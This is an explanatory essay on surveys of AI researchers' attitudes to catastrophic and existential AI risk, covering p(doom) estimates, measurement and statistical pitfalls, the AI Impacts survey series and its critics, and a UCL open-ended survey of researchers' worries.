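# What predicts AI researchers' and technologists' attitudes toward catastrophic risk

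## The question and how attitudes to AI catastrophe are measured

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its own future. Survey researchers, psychologists and forecasters have gathered a fair amount of evidence on who holds which views and which personal characteristics are associated with being concerned or unconcerned.

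AI researchers with similar expertise disagree about catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply concerned about the technology, but LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Insiders call a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe a p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts his at 99.99%, according to a collection of estimates in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same collection quotes LeCun calling the outcome "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10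 to 25%. Hinton gives 10 to 20%, though he thinks anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

The reasons people give may help explain why their estimates range from almost nothing to almost certainty. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared LeCun's with Yampolskiy's. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about forecasts and causes, namely how fast AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy likened permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine.

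That locates the disagreement but doesn't explain why the fast forecast seems obvious to one expert and silly to another. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why, but LeCun does. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. A critic could say the same of LeCun, who has founded an AI company. Both are claims that some fact about a person, other than the arguments, predicts what that person believes. They can be tested to some extent, but only once it is clear what "believes" covers.

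### Four things that pass for one attitude

Researchers who study attitudes to a danger may measure how likely a person thinks it is, how much the person worries about it, what priority they give it over other problems, or what policies and personal actions they favour. For example, Ines, a hypothetical engineer, might be asked four different questions in four different studies.

| Component | A question that measures it | Ines's answer |
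|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is it that AI causes human extinction this century? | 10% |
| Worry | How worried are you about this? | Not very |
| Priority | Which three AI risks concern you most? | Cyberattacks, fraud, job losses |
| Policy and action | Should governments require safety tests? Where do you work? | Yes; at a frontier AI company |

A frontier AI company is one that builds the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Ines's answers don't contradict each other. She may think her employer is more careful than its rivals, or she may accept more danger for a given benefit than most people would. The latter is risk tolerance, which is separate from how likely she thinks the danger is. But she would count as alarmed in a study that measured probabilities and as calm in one that measured worry, and a study that inferred beliefs from employment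 would probably misclassify her.

People who share a concern about AI catastrophe can act on it differently. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also considers current risks low, as Maxwell wrote in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026). Worry varies within the companies too. Forlini relays a *Financial Times* report that some staff at the leading developers have sought counselling or taken time off for fear that their work could do serious harm.

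Many US adults want AI regulated but worry little about its effects in daily life. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) presents a poll of 2,444 US adults, weighted to match the population. About 70% wanted AI regulated, and 72% worried little or not at all about these effects, so at least 42% must have been in both groups.

Experts show a similar pattern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put nine statements to 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of these, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Reporting only one of these results could make the same respondents seem either dismissive of AI catastrophe or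 concerned about it.

Priority is also relative. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI. Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns and twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the gap may come from the design, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Even so, someone can leave extinction off a list of three because three other risks seem more pressing, so the omission is very weak evidence of how probable they think extinction is.

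Probability looks like the cleanest of the four measures, but a figure means little unless one knows the outcome, period and conditions it refers to. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. That sounds close to Hinton's number, but the panel's threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions and rights. A single very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. When the panel assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, its estimate fell to 12%.

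Psychologists have compared measures like these most carefully for dangers other than AI. *Threat and Worry (Often) Go Together; Salience Stands Apart* (Bomm, Bergmann and Bakker, 2026) analysed answers from 1,863 Dutch people about twelve social problems, from inflation to climate change. For every problem, people rated its importance higher than their worry about it, and their worry higher than their sense of threat. The survey always asked about importance first, which may have influenced the answers, but the gaps between importance and the other two measures were mostly large. *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern* (van der Linden, 2017) emphasises that people find climate change hard to experience directly. In that respect it is the nearest parallel to AI, since nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

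### Predictors and the strength of a link

A predictor is a characteristic that correlates with a view, whether or not it causes that view. Possible predictors of attitudes to AI risk fall into three groups, which can overlap. Traits are features of the person, such as gender, age or willingness to take risks. Incentives are what the person stands to gain or lose, such as a salary, shares, a research grant or a reputation. Social affiliations are connections to people whose opinions the person is exposed to, such as colleagues, friends or members of a movement like effective altruism. A job at Anthropic, for example, provides both incentives and a social circle, so researchers can't separate the two if a survey records only the employer.

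The usual measure of a link is the correlation coefficient, written r. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and either extreme means that one quantity fixes the other exactly. Most correlations between personal characteristics and opinions sit much closer to 0, and their size is easy to misjudge. Suppose that of 200 researchers, 100 work in industry and 100 at universities, and that 100 of the 200 think the risk overstated. With two evenly split yes/no variables like these, r is just the difference between the two groups' percentages:

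| | Think risk overstated | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| University | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Here r = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2. The 20-point gap is newsworthy, but it is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Someone who knows the person's employer will guess right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by flipping a coin.

Statisticians also express this as r squared, the share of variance explained. The variance of a yes/no answer is the proportion of yeses times the proportion of noes. Across all 200 researchers that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and within either group it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Knowing the kind of employer therefore reduces the variance by 0.01, which is 4% of 0.25 and matches an r of 0.2 squared. The other 96% is variation among people with the same kind of employer.

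Real correlations are often smaller than this. *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2020) used interviews with 44,387 people in 23 countries. Right-leaning politics correlated with worry about climate change at −0.11, which is about 1% of the variance, although many people consider climate change one of the major political divides. Even the expectation that climate change would have bad effects correlated with worry at only 0.29, or roughly 8% of the variance, so expecting something to go badly and worrying about it are only loosely related.

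The choice of measure also changes how strong a predictor appears. Across Bomm and colleagues' twelve problems, the average correlation with political ideology, ignoring direction, was 0.14 for threat, 0.16 for worry and 0.23 for importance. Two studies of AI researchers could therefore report quite different effects of gender, for example, simply because one measured beliefs about probability and the other measured priorities.

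### Four ways a link can arise

A survey might find that industry researchers are less worried about catastrophe than academics. Working in industry may have made them less worried, through the salary or the company of relaxed colleagues. Their views may instead have influenced where they work, if relaxed people took the jobs and anxious people turned them down or resigned. A third factor could also explain both, such as a temperament that draws people to fast-moving companies and makes dangers seem remote.

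The remaining possibility is selection, where the pattern comes from who enters a group or who answers the survey. Selection can produce a correlation among respondents even when there is none in the population. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 industry researchers and 1,000 academics, exactly half of each group thinks the risk is overstated. In industry, 15% of those who think so respond, but only 10% of the others do, perhaps because worried employees are reluctant to express their doubts in writing. Among academics the rates are reversed, because the worried ones are keen to respond. The survey receives 75 "overstated" answers and 50 others from industry, and 50 "overstated" answers and 75 others from academics. The share answering "overstated" is therefore 60% in industry and 40% in academia, a correlation of r = 0.2, although the true correlation is zero. Response rates this low are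 normal in this kind of research, and the rate in Field's survey was about 10%.

Selection and reverse influence overlap when the characteristic is membership of something, since people choose employers and movements partly for their views. The distinction still matters in practice, because an AI company's staff will grow calmer over the years if the job changes their minds, but will already be calm when they join if calm people are the ones who apply.

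Separating these explanations takes more than a single survey. Following the same people over time shows whether the view or the job came first. Comparing people who are alike on a third factor removes that factor's influence, but only if researchers measured it. An experiment is better because random assignment makes what people receive independent of their history. Field, for example, randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts to read. But researchers can't randomly assign gender or childhood, and they could rarely assign an employer.

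### Chance findings

Samples can also show correlations by chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the population contained none, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. For a sample of n respondents, a correlation must be larger than roughly 2 divided by the square root of n to be significant. That threshold is about 0.19 for Field's 111 experts and about 0.01 for 44,387 interviews, where a link that explained a hundredth of one percent of the variance would be significant. A significant correlation is therefore probably not zero, but it isn't necessarily large. Small samples also often miss real correlations. If a trait correlated with concern at 0.1 in the population, a survey of 111 people would fail to find a significant correlation about four times in five.

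At the conventional 0.05 threshold, one in twenty tests of a non-existent link will come out significant on average. A researcher who tests twenty useless predictors should therefore expect one false positive, and has a 64% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Testing the same twenty against all four components of an attitude raises the expected number to four. A study can easily reach twenty predictors by including gender, age, country, employer, seniority, politics and a personality questionnaire.

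The remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. Bomm and colleagues used the Bonferroni–Holm method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Once a p-value is above its threshold, that result and all those after it count as not significant.

In Field's survey, familiarity with instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on, correlated at −0.23 with thinking AI's risks are overstated. Taken alone, a correlation of that size in about 111 people has a p-value near 0.02. But Field asked about four safety concepts and nine statements, which makes 36 pairings, and one or two of those would fall below 0.05 by chance. The result is therefore worth following up, but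 it is weak evidence. For a diagram linking the beliefs to one another, Field kept only correlations of at least 0.25, which at this sample size is a stricter cutoff than p < 0.05, so those links deserve somewhat more trust.

### Who counts as a researcher

Surveys of "AI researchers" cover different populations. The most widely quoted one, from 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes, so it excluded engineers at frontier companies who build models but never publish. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, 2026) drew on a broader population, which Ananya Karanam of University College London describes as more than 4,000 researchers across industry, academia and government in over 90 countries. "Technologist" is an even looser term. It can include software engineers,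 product managers, founders and investors, and their knowledge of machine learning varies widely, with some never having trained a model.

The differences between these groups are large enough that the mix of people sampled can change the overall result. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, Field's AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly towards agreement. A sample made up half of safety researchers and half of academics would have averaged 2.42, towards disagreement. The safety group had at most ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so its exact average deserves little weight.

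For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted a question from the 2023 survey and asked it of people attending a Harvard talk by Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Before the talk, the median answer from the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was in the 40 to 60% band, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in the earlier survey. Kestin and Soares list several reasons for the gap: the audience chose to attend, more than two years had passed, the answers came in bands, and the new wording told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In the audience, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When asked the same question, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

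Both the researchers' 5% and the audience's 50% may be skewed. Kestin and Soares note that researchers' technical knowledge might raise their estimates, while their choice of career might lower them. Someone who expected AI to end in disaster had a good reason to stay out of the field, unless they joined to work on safety, in which case they would raise the average.

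## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of catastrophe

The researchers' median of 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. People who put the same question to other groups, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard, usually compare their results with its figures. For one earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts instead wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, so it is clear who was eligible and how many of them answered.

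### Sampling and the age of the answers

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts sampled researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 of those people (15%) answered at least one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

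AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who has led the series from the start, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics, that the results were coming soon. A year later, the 2023 answers were still the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the main extinction question and compared their answers with those researchers gave in October 2023. The researchers' answers are now more than three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

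*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a view about policy, so it can't update the 5%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by contrast, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Opinion may have moved a long way since then, or the two surveys may have differed in their questions and respondents.

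### The questions and the answers

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey gave two estimates of the chance of catastrophe. For the first, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as a rapid rise in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

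For the second estimate, each respondent received one of three wordings at random. Under the main wording, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the loss-of-control wording, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year wording added "within the next 100 years" to the main one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues add the share of people who answered 10% or more.

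| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad", out of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean is three times the median on the main wording because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 70%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is 16%. If the most worried researcher changes 70 to 30, the mean drops below 12% and the median stays at 5%. The real answers are skewed in the same way. Grace (2023) plotted every answer from the 2022 round and showed that 9% of respondents put at least 50% on extremely bad outcomes. Those respondents contribute at least 4.5 points to that year's mean of 14%.

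Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, nearly half gave 10% or more, and some gave close to zero, so "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction" is a poor summary. It is also unclear which outcomes they had in mind, because the question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, since some respondents said in written comments that they were thinking of other outcomes.

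The two groups' answers differed less than the medians of 5% and 10% in the table suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 47% for the main wording and 51% for the loss-of-control wording, and a four-point gap between random groups of this size could be due to chance. Perfectly consistent respondents would have given lower probabilities for the loss-of-control wording, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

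Respondents who gave high estimates of the danger often viewed AI favourably. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes. More than half attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, yet 70% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. Field's experts had similarly mixed views.

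The median for extremely bad outcomes was the same in all three rounds, while other answers moved.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The tail can change while the median stays steady. The share of researchers who put at least 50% on extremely bad outcomes tripled from 3% to 9% between 2016 and 2022, according to Grace. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who put at least 10% on such outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. For the group as a whole, then, shorter timelines did not come with more fear. Each round sampled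 different people, however, and the two could still be linked among individuals.

### Differences between groups of researchers

Grace and colleagues broke the 2023 answers down by several characteristics. In the table below, region means where a respondent did their undergraduate degree. Prior thought means how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the table compares people who said "a lot" or "a great deal" with those who said "a little" or "very little".

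| Groups compared | Median, extinction or disempowerment | Median, "extremely bad" | Median, "extremely good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry / academia | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 12.75% / 10% |
| Asia / North America | 10% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 15% / 10% |
| More / less prior thought | 9% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 15% / 10% |

The median probability of catastrophe did not differ by employer, though people in industry were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes. A reanalysis of the 2022 data reportedly found more worry among industry and early-career respondents. The 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents and shows no such gap by employer, so any effect of employer is probably small or unstable.

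Researchers educated in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. Because these are round numbers, the underlying difference may be modest. The researchers educated in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than everyone else, which could explain some of the higher figure, since an early arrival leaves more time for things to go wrong. But they were also more hopeful about extremely good outcomes, so it would be misleading to call them the pessimists of the sample.

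People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave a higher probability on the extinction question, 9% instead of 5%, and put more weight on extremely good outcomes. Thinking about the arguments may raise a person's estimate, but as Grace and colleagues point out, people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

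Answers differed little by career stage. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59.0% of those with more than 1,000 citations, 56.3% of those with more than 10,000, and 54.7% of those who had started their PhD by 2003. The clearest pattern was by years in the current field. The share was 54.4% among those with at least five years, 51.4% with at least ten and 48.0% with at least twenty. Even this is a weak predictor. If a tenth of respondents had spent at least twenty years in their field, the correlation between belonging to that group and giving at least a 5% chance would be about −0.07, which would explain less than half a percent of the variance.

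The only gender difference Grace and colleagues report is that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, and they don't say by how much. They asked which area of AI respondents had worked in longest but published no risk estimates by area. The closest comparison they published is by venue. People who had published only at the venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML.

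None of these characteristics predicts an individual researcher's answer well. Group medians differ by at most five points, while individual answers range from zero to near certainty.

### Who didn't answer

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not take part, and a modest difference in willingness to respond can distort the result in a way the answers alone would not reveal. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 researchers are concerned about catastrophe, and 20% of them respond, compared with 15% of the others. That gives 80 answers from concerned researchers and 90 from the rest. The response rate is 17%, the same as in 2022, but 47% of respondents are concerned, compared with 40% of all researchers.

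In general, the odds of concern among respondents equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates. In the example, the true odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the ratio is 20 to 15, or 1.33. Their product is 0.89, so 47% of respondents are concerned.

The rule also gives the amount of bias needed to overturn the headline result. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes, or odds of 1.37. If researchers with that view were 1.37 times as likely to answer as everyone else, only half of those invited would hold it, and any larger bias would push the true median below 5%. With an overall response rate of 15%, the gap between the groups would not be large, since about 17.3% of the more worried group and 12.7% of the less worried group would have answered.

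AI Impacts took several steps to prevent a biased sample. It described the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress, with no mention of risk. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which invitations offering payment drew substantially more responses than those that didn't. It also sent at least four reminders.

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with people's forecasts, so correcting for them would change little. Where region matters, the correction would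 raise the estimate of risk slightly, because people in regions with lower response rates gave higher numbers. The comparison can't rule out that respondents and non-respondents hold different views about extinction, because two people with the same job, gender and citation count may disagree, and nobody can look up the opinion of a person who didn't answer.

About 95% of people who started the survey reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. However, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They may have included sceptics who disliked what they saw, although only the last of the three pages they could view mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 would have put less than 5% on extremely bad outcomes, including them would have lowered the share giving 5% or more only from 58% to 49%.

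The most persuasive check on whether the survey mainly attracted people already worried about AI uses respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken it to express alarm. AI Impacts found that their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the subject, so committed safety researchers can't have been more than a small part of the sample.

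This check addresses an excess of worried enthusiasts but not a shortage of sceptics, who may have recognised the organisers' names and deleted the email. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain themselves, and two of the 12 who did so said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are far too few to settle the matter. Another weakness of the check is that the respondents least likely to be biased by interest have also thought least about their answers.

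Other teams' results suggest some caution about the exact figure. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML about the same five outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, as Grace and colleagues note. About 20% of those invited took part, a higher response rate than AI Impacts got in 2022 or 2023. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked computational linguistics researchers whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed. Both results still show that a substantial minority take the possibility seriously.

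### Wording and format

AI Impacts' question wording affected researchers' forecasts of when AI would reach certain milestones far more than any personal characteristic affected their estimates of risk. Some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, while others gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both formats measure the same belief, but the combined answers put the 50% point 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

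The gap was even larger when AI Impacts asked about jobs. Researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

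The most extreme example is a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The gap for extinction caused by AI was similar, at nearly six orders of magnitude. The respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers or experienced forecasters.

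This experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. A percentage scale may lead people to choose among whole numbers and make 1% feel like the smallest reasonable answer. Examples such as lightning may also pull answers down by suggesting that the right number is similarly small.

Grace doubts that the effect explains the researchers' 5%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or much more, and it would be odd if all of them had been trying to express tiny probabilities. She adds that people who have thought a lot about AI risk have probably come across other low-probability events, yet they give higher estimates.

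The argument about whole numbers is good evidence that respondents didn't mistype a tiny probability. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that many of them had no settled probability and formed one on the spot, in which case the examples they saw could greatly affect their answers. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though their training may make them less susceptible. Asking a random half of a future sample for odds of "1 in X" would show how large the effect is.

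### The dispute over asking for probabilities

Some researchers object to the survey's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected in particular to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

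The published results answer part of Dietterich's complaint. Of the questions about catastrophe, only the five-outcome one told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and its mean was lower than those for the three extinction wordings. The loss-of-control wording outlined a mechanism, and answers to it were no lower. Grace also notes that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they were asked about extinction. A more general version of the complaint remains, which is that a survey that keeps asking about extinction makes it seem a normal thing to expect. Comparing wordings of the extinction question can't test that, because every respondent received some version of it.

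Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that busy senior people ignore such invitations, so the sample would lean towards junior researchers. She also said that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Highly cited researchers did respond less often, but those who responded gave much the same answers as everyone else. There is no comparable evidence about researchers who publish at the ethics conferences, who might well have been less willing to treat extinction as the central danger.

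Critics have also pointed to the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American describes Open Philanthropy as a promoter of effective altruism, the movement LeCun accuses of having an agenda. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. She also told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI-driven extinction. AI Impacts has released the questions and anonymised answers, so critics can check them for bias.

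A team at University College London, which asked AI researchers about their hopes and worries rather than for probabilities, objects to treating them as forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast poorly even in their own subjects. The answers also differ so widely that most must be wrong. Other groups with some claim to expertise disagree with the researchers. Leaders of AI safety organisations give much higher medians, and superforecasters, people with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, give much lower ones.

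Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people used to assume that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax, and the surveys showed that this assumption was false. Second, governments must decide whether to speed up AI or regulate it, and any such decision depends on somebody's guess about the future, stated or not. The first reason holds even if every respondent forecasts badly, because it depends only on what researchers believe. The second holds only if their guesses are better than the alternatives, and the surveys provide no evidence that they are. Grace says the numbers are rough estimates and a reason to investigate the danger more carefully.

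## Surveys that ask AI researchers what worries them

A survey that asks for the probability of extinction prompts every respondent to think about it. O'Donovan and four colleagues at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of answers mentioned existential risk, whereas half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. The UCL team presented its result in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The subtitle overstates the result, because the survey asked only about each person's greatest worry.

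### Who answered the UCL survey

The team built its mailing list from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. It gathered 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had 165,226 authors. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires.

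The UCL survey's published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it, but the team analysed answers from 4.3% of the people it invited. AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, had a response rate of 15%, while the UCL team offered no payment. The UCL sample is also broader, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

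Such a low response rate would be a serious problem for estimating a median, but it matters less for the finding that few people name existential risk. The true share naming it would still be small if researchers preoccupied with extinction were half as likely to respond as everyone else (about 6.6%) or twice as likely (about 1.7%).

According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the respondents said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. When the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the British public in 2023, 28% said the risks outweigh the benefits.

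### What the researchers wrote

The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. Each answer could go into up to three, so the shares add up to about 137%. The table lists the most common worries and those most related to catastrophic risk.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
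| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. The team put one respondent's worry about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category, though it would count as a catastrophe in AI Impacts' question. Alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, is also central to most arguments that AI could cause extinction. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%, or less if the team counted some answers in more than one row. That would make worries of this kind about as common as malicious use, the largest single category.

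Other categories would also grow if merged. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI when the team combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Some of the alignment answers may be about ordinary mistakes in important decisions. The safest reading is that between 3% and 12% of answers named a worry about advanced AI escaping control or overpowering people.

### How 3% and half can both be right

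If the UCL and AI Impacts surveys described the same 1,000 researchers, about 500 would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more, and 34 would name existential risk as their greatest worry. The results are compatible, but only if more than nine in ten of those 500 worry more about another problem, even assuming that all 34 are among them.

A researcher might think that AI-generated misinformation is certain, because it is already happening, and that extinction has a 5% chance of happening at some unknown date. AI Impacts' main question set no deadline. People also tend to worry about what they have seen, and they answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. For example, someone who had just spent a week marking essays written by a chatbot might well answer "deskilling".

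The answers are still odd, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, and few of the other dangers in the table could plausibly do that much harm. Someone who ranked dangers by multiplying probability by damage would name extinction even at a much lower probability. Most people don't decide what to worry about this way, so the answers needn't be irrational. But they may also mean that many researchers don't fully believe the probabilities they give, or are thinking of an outcome less terrible than everyone dying.

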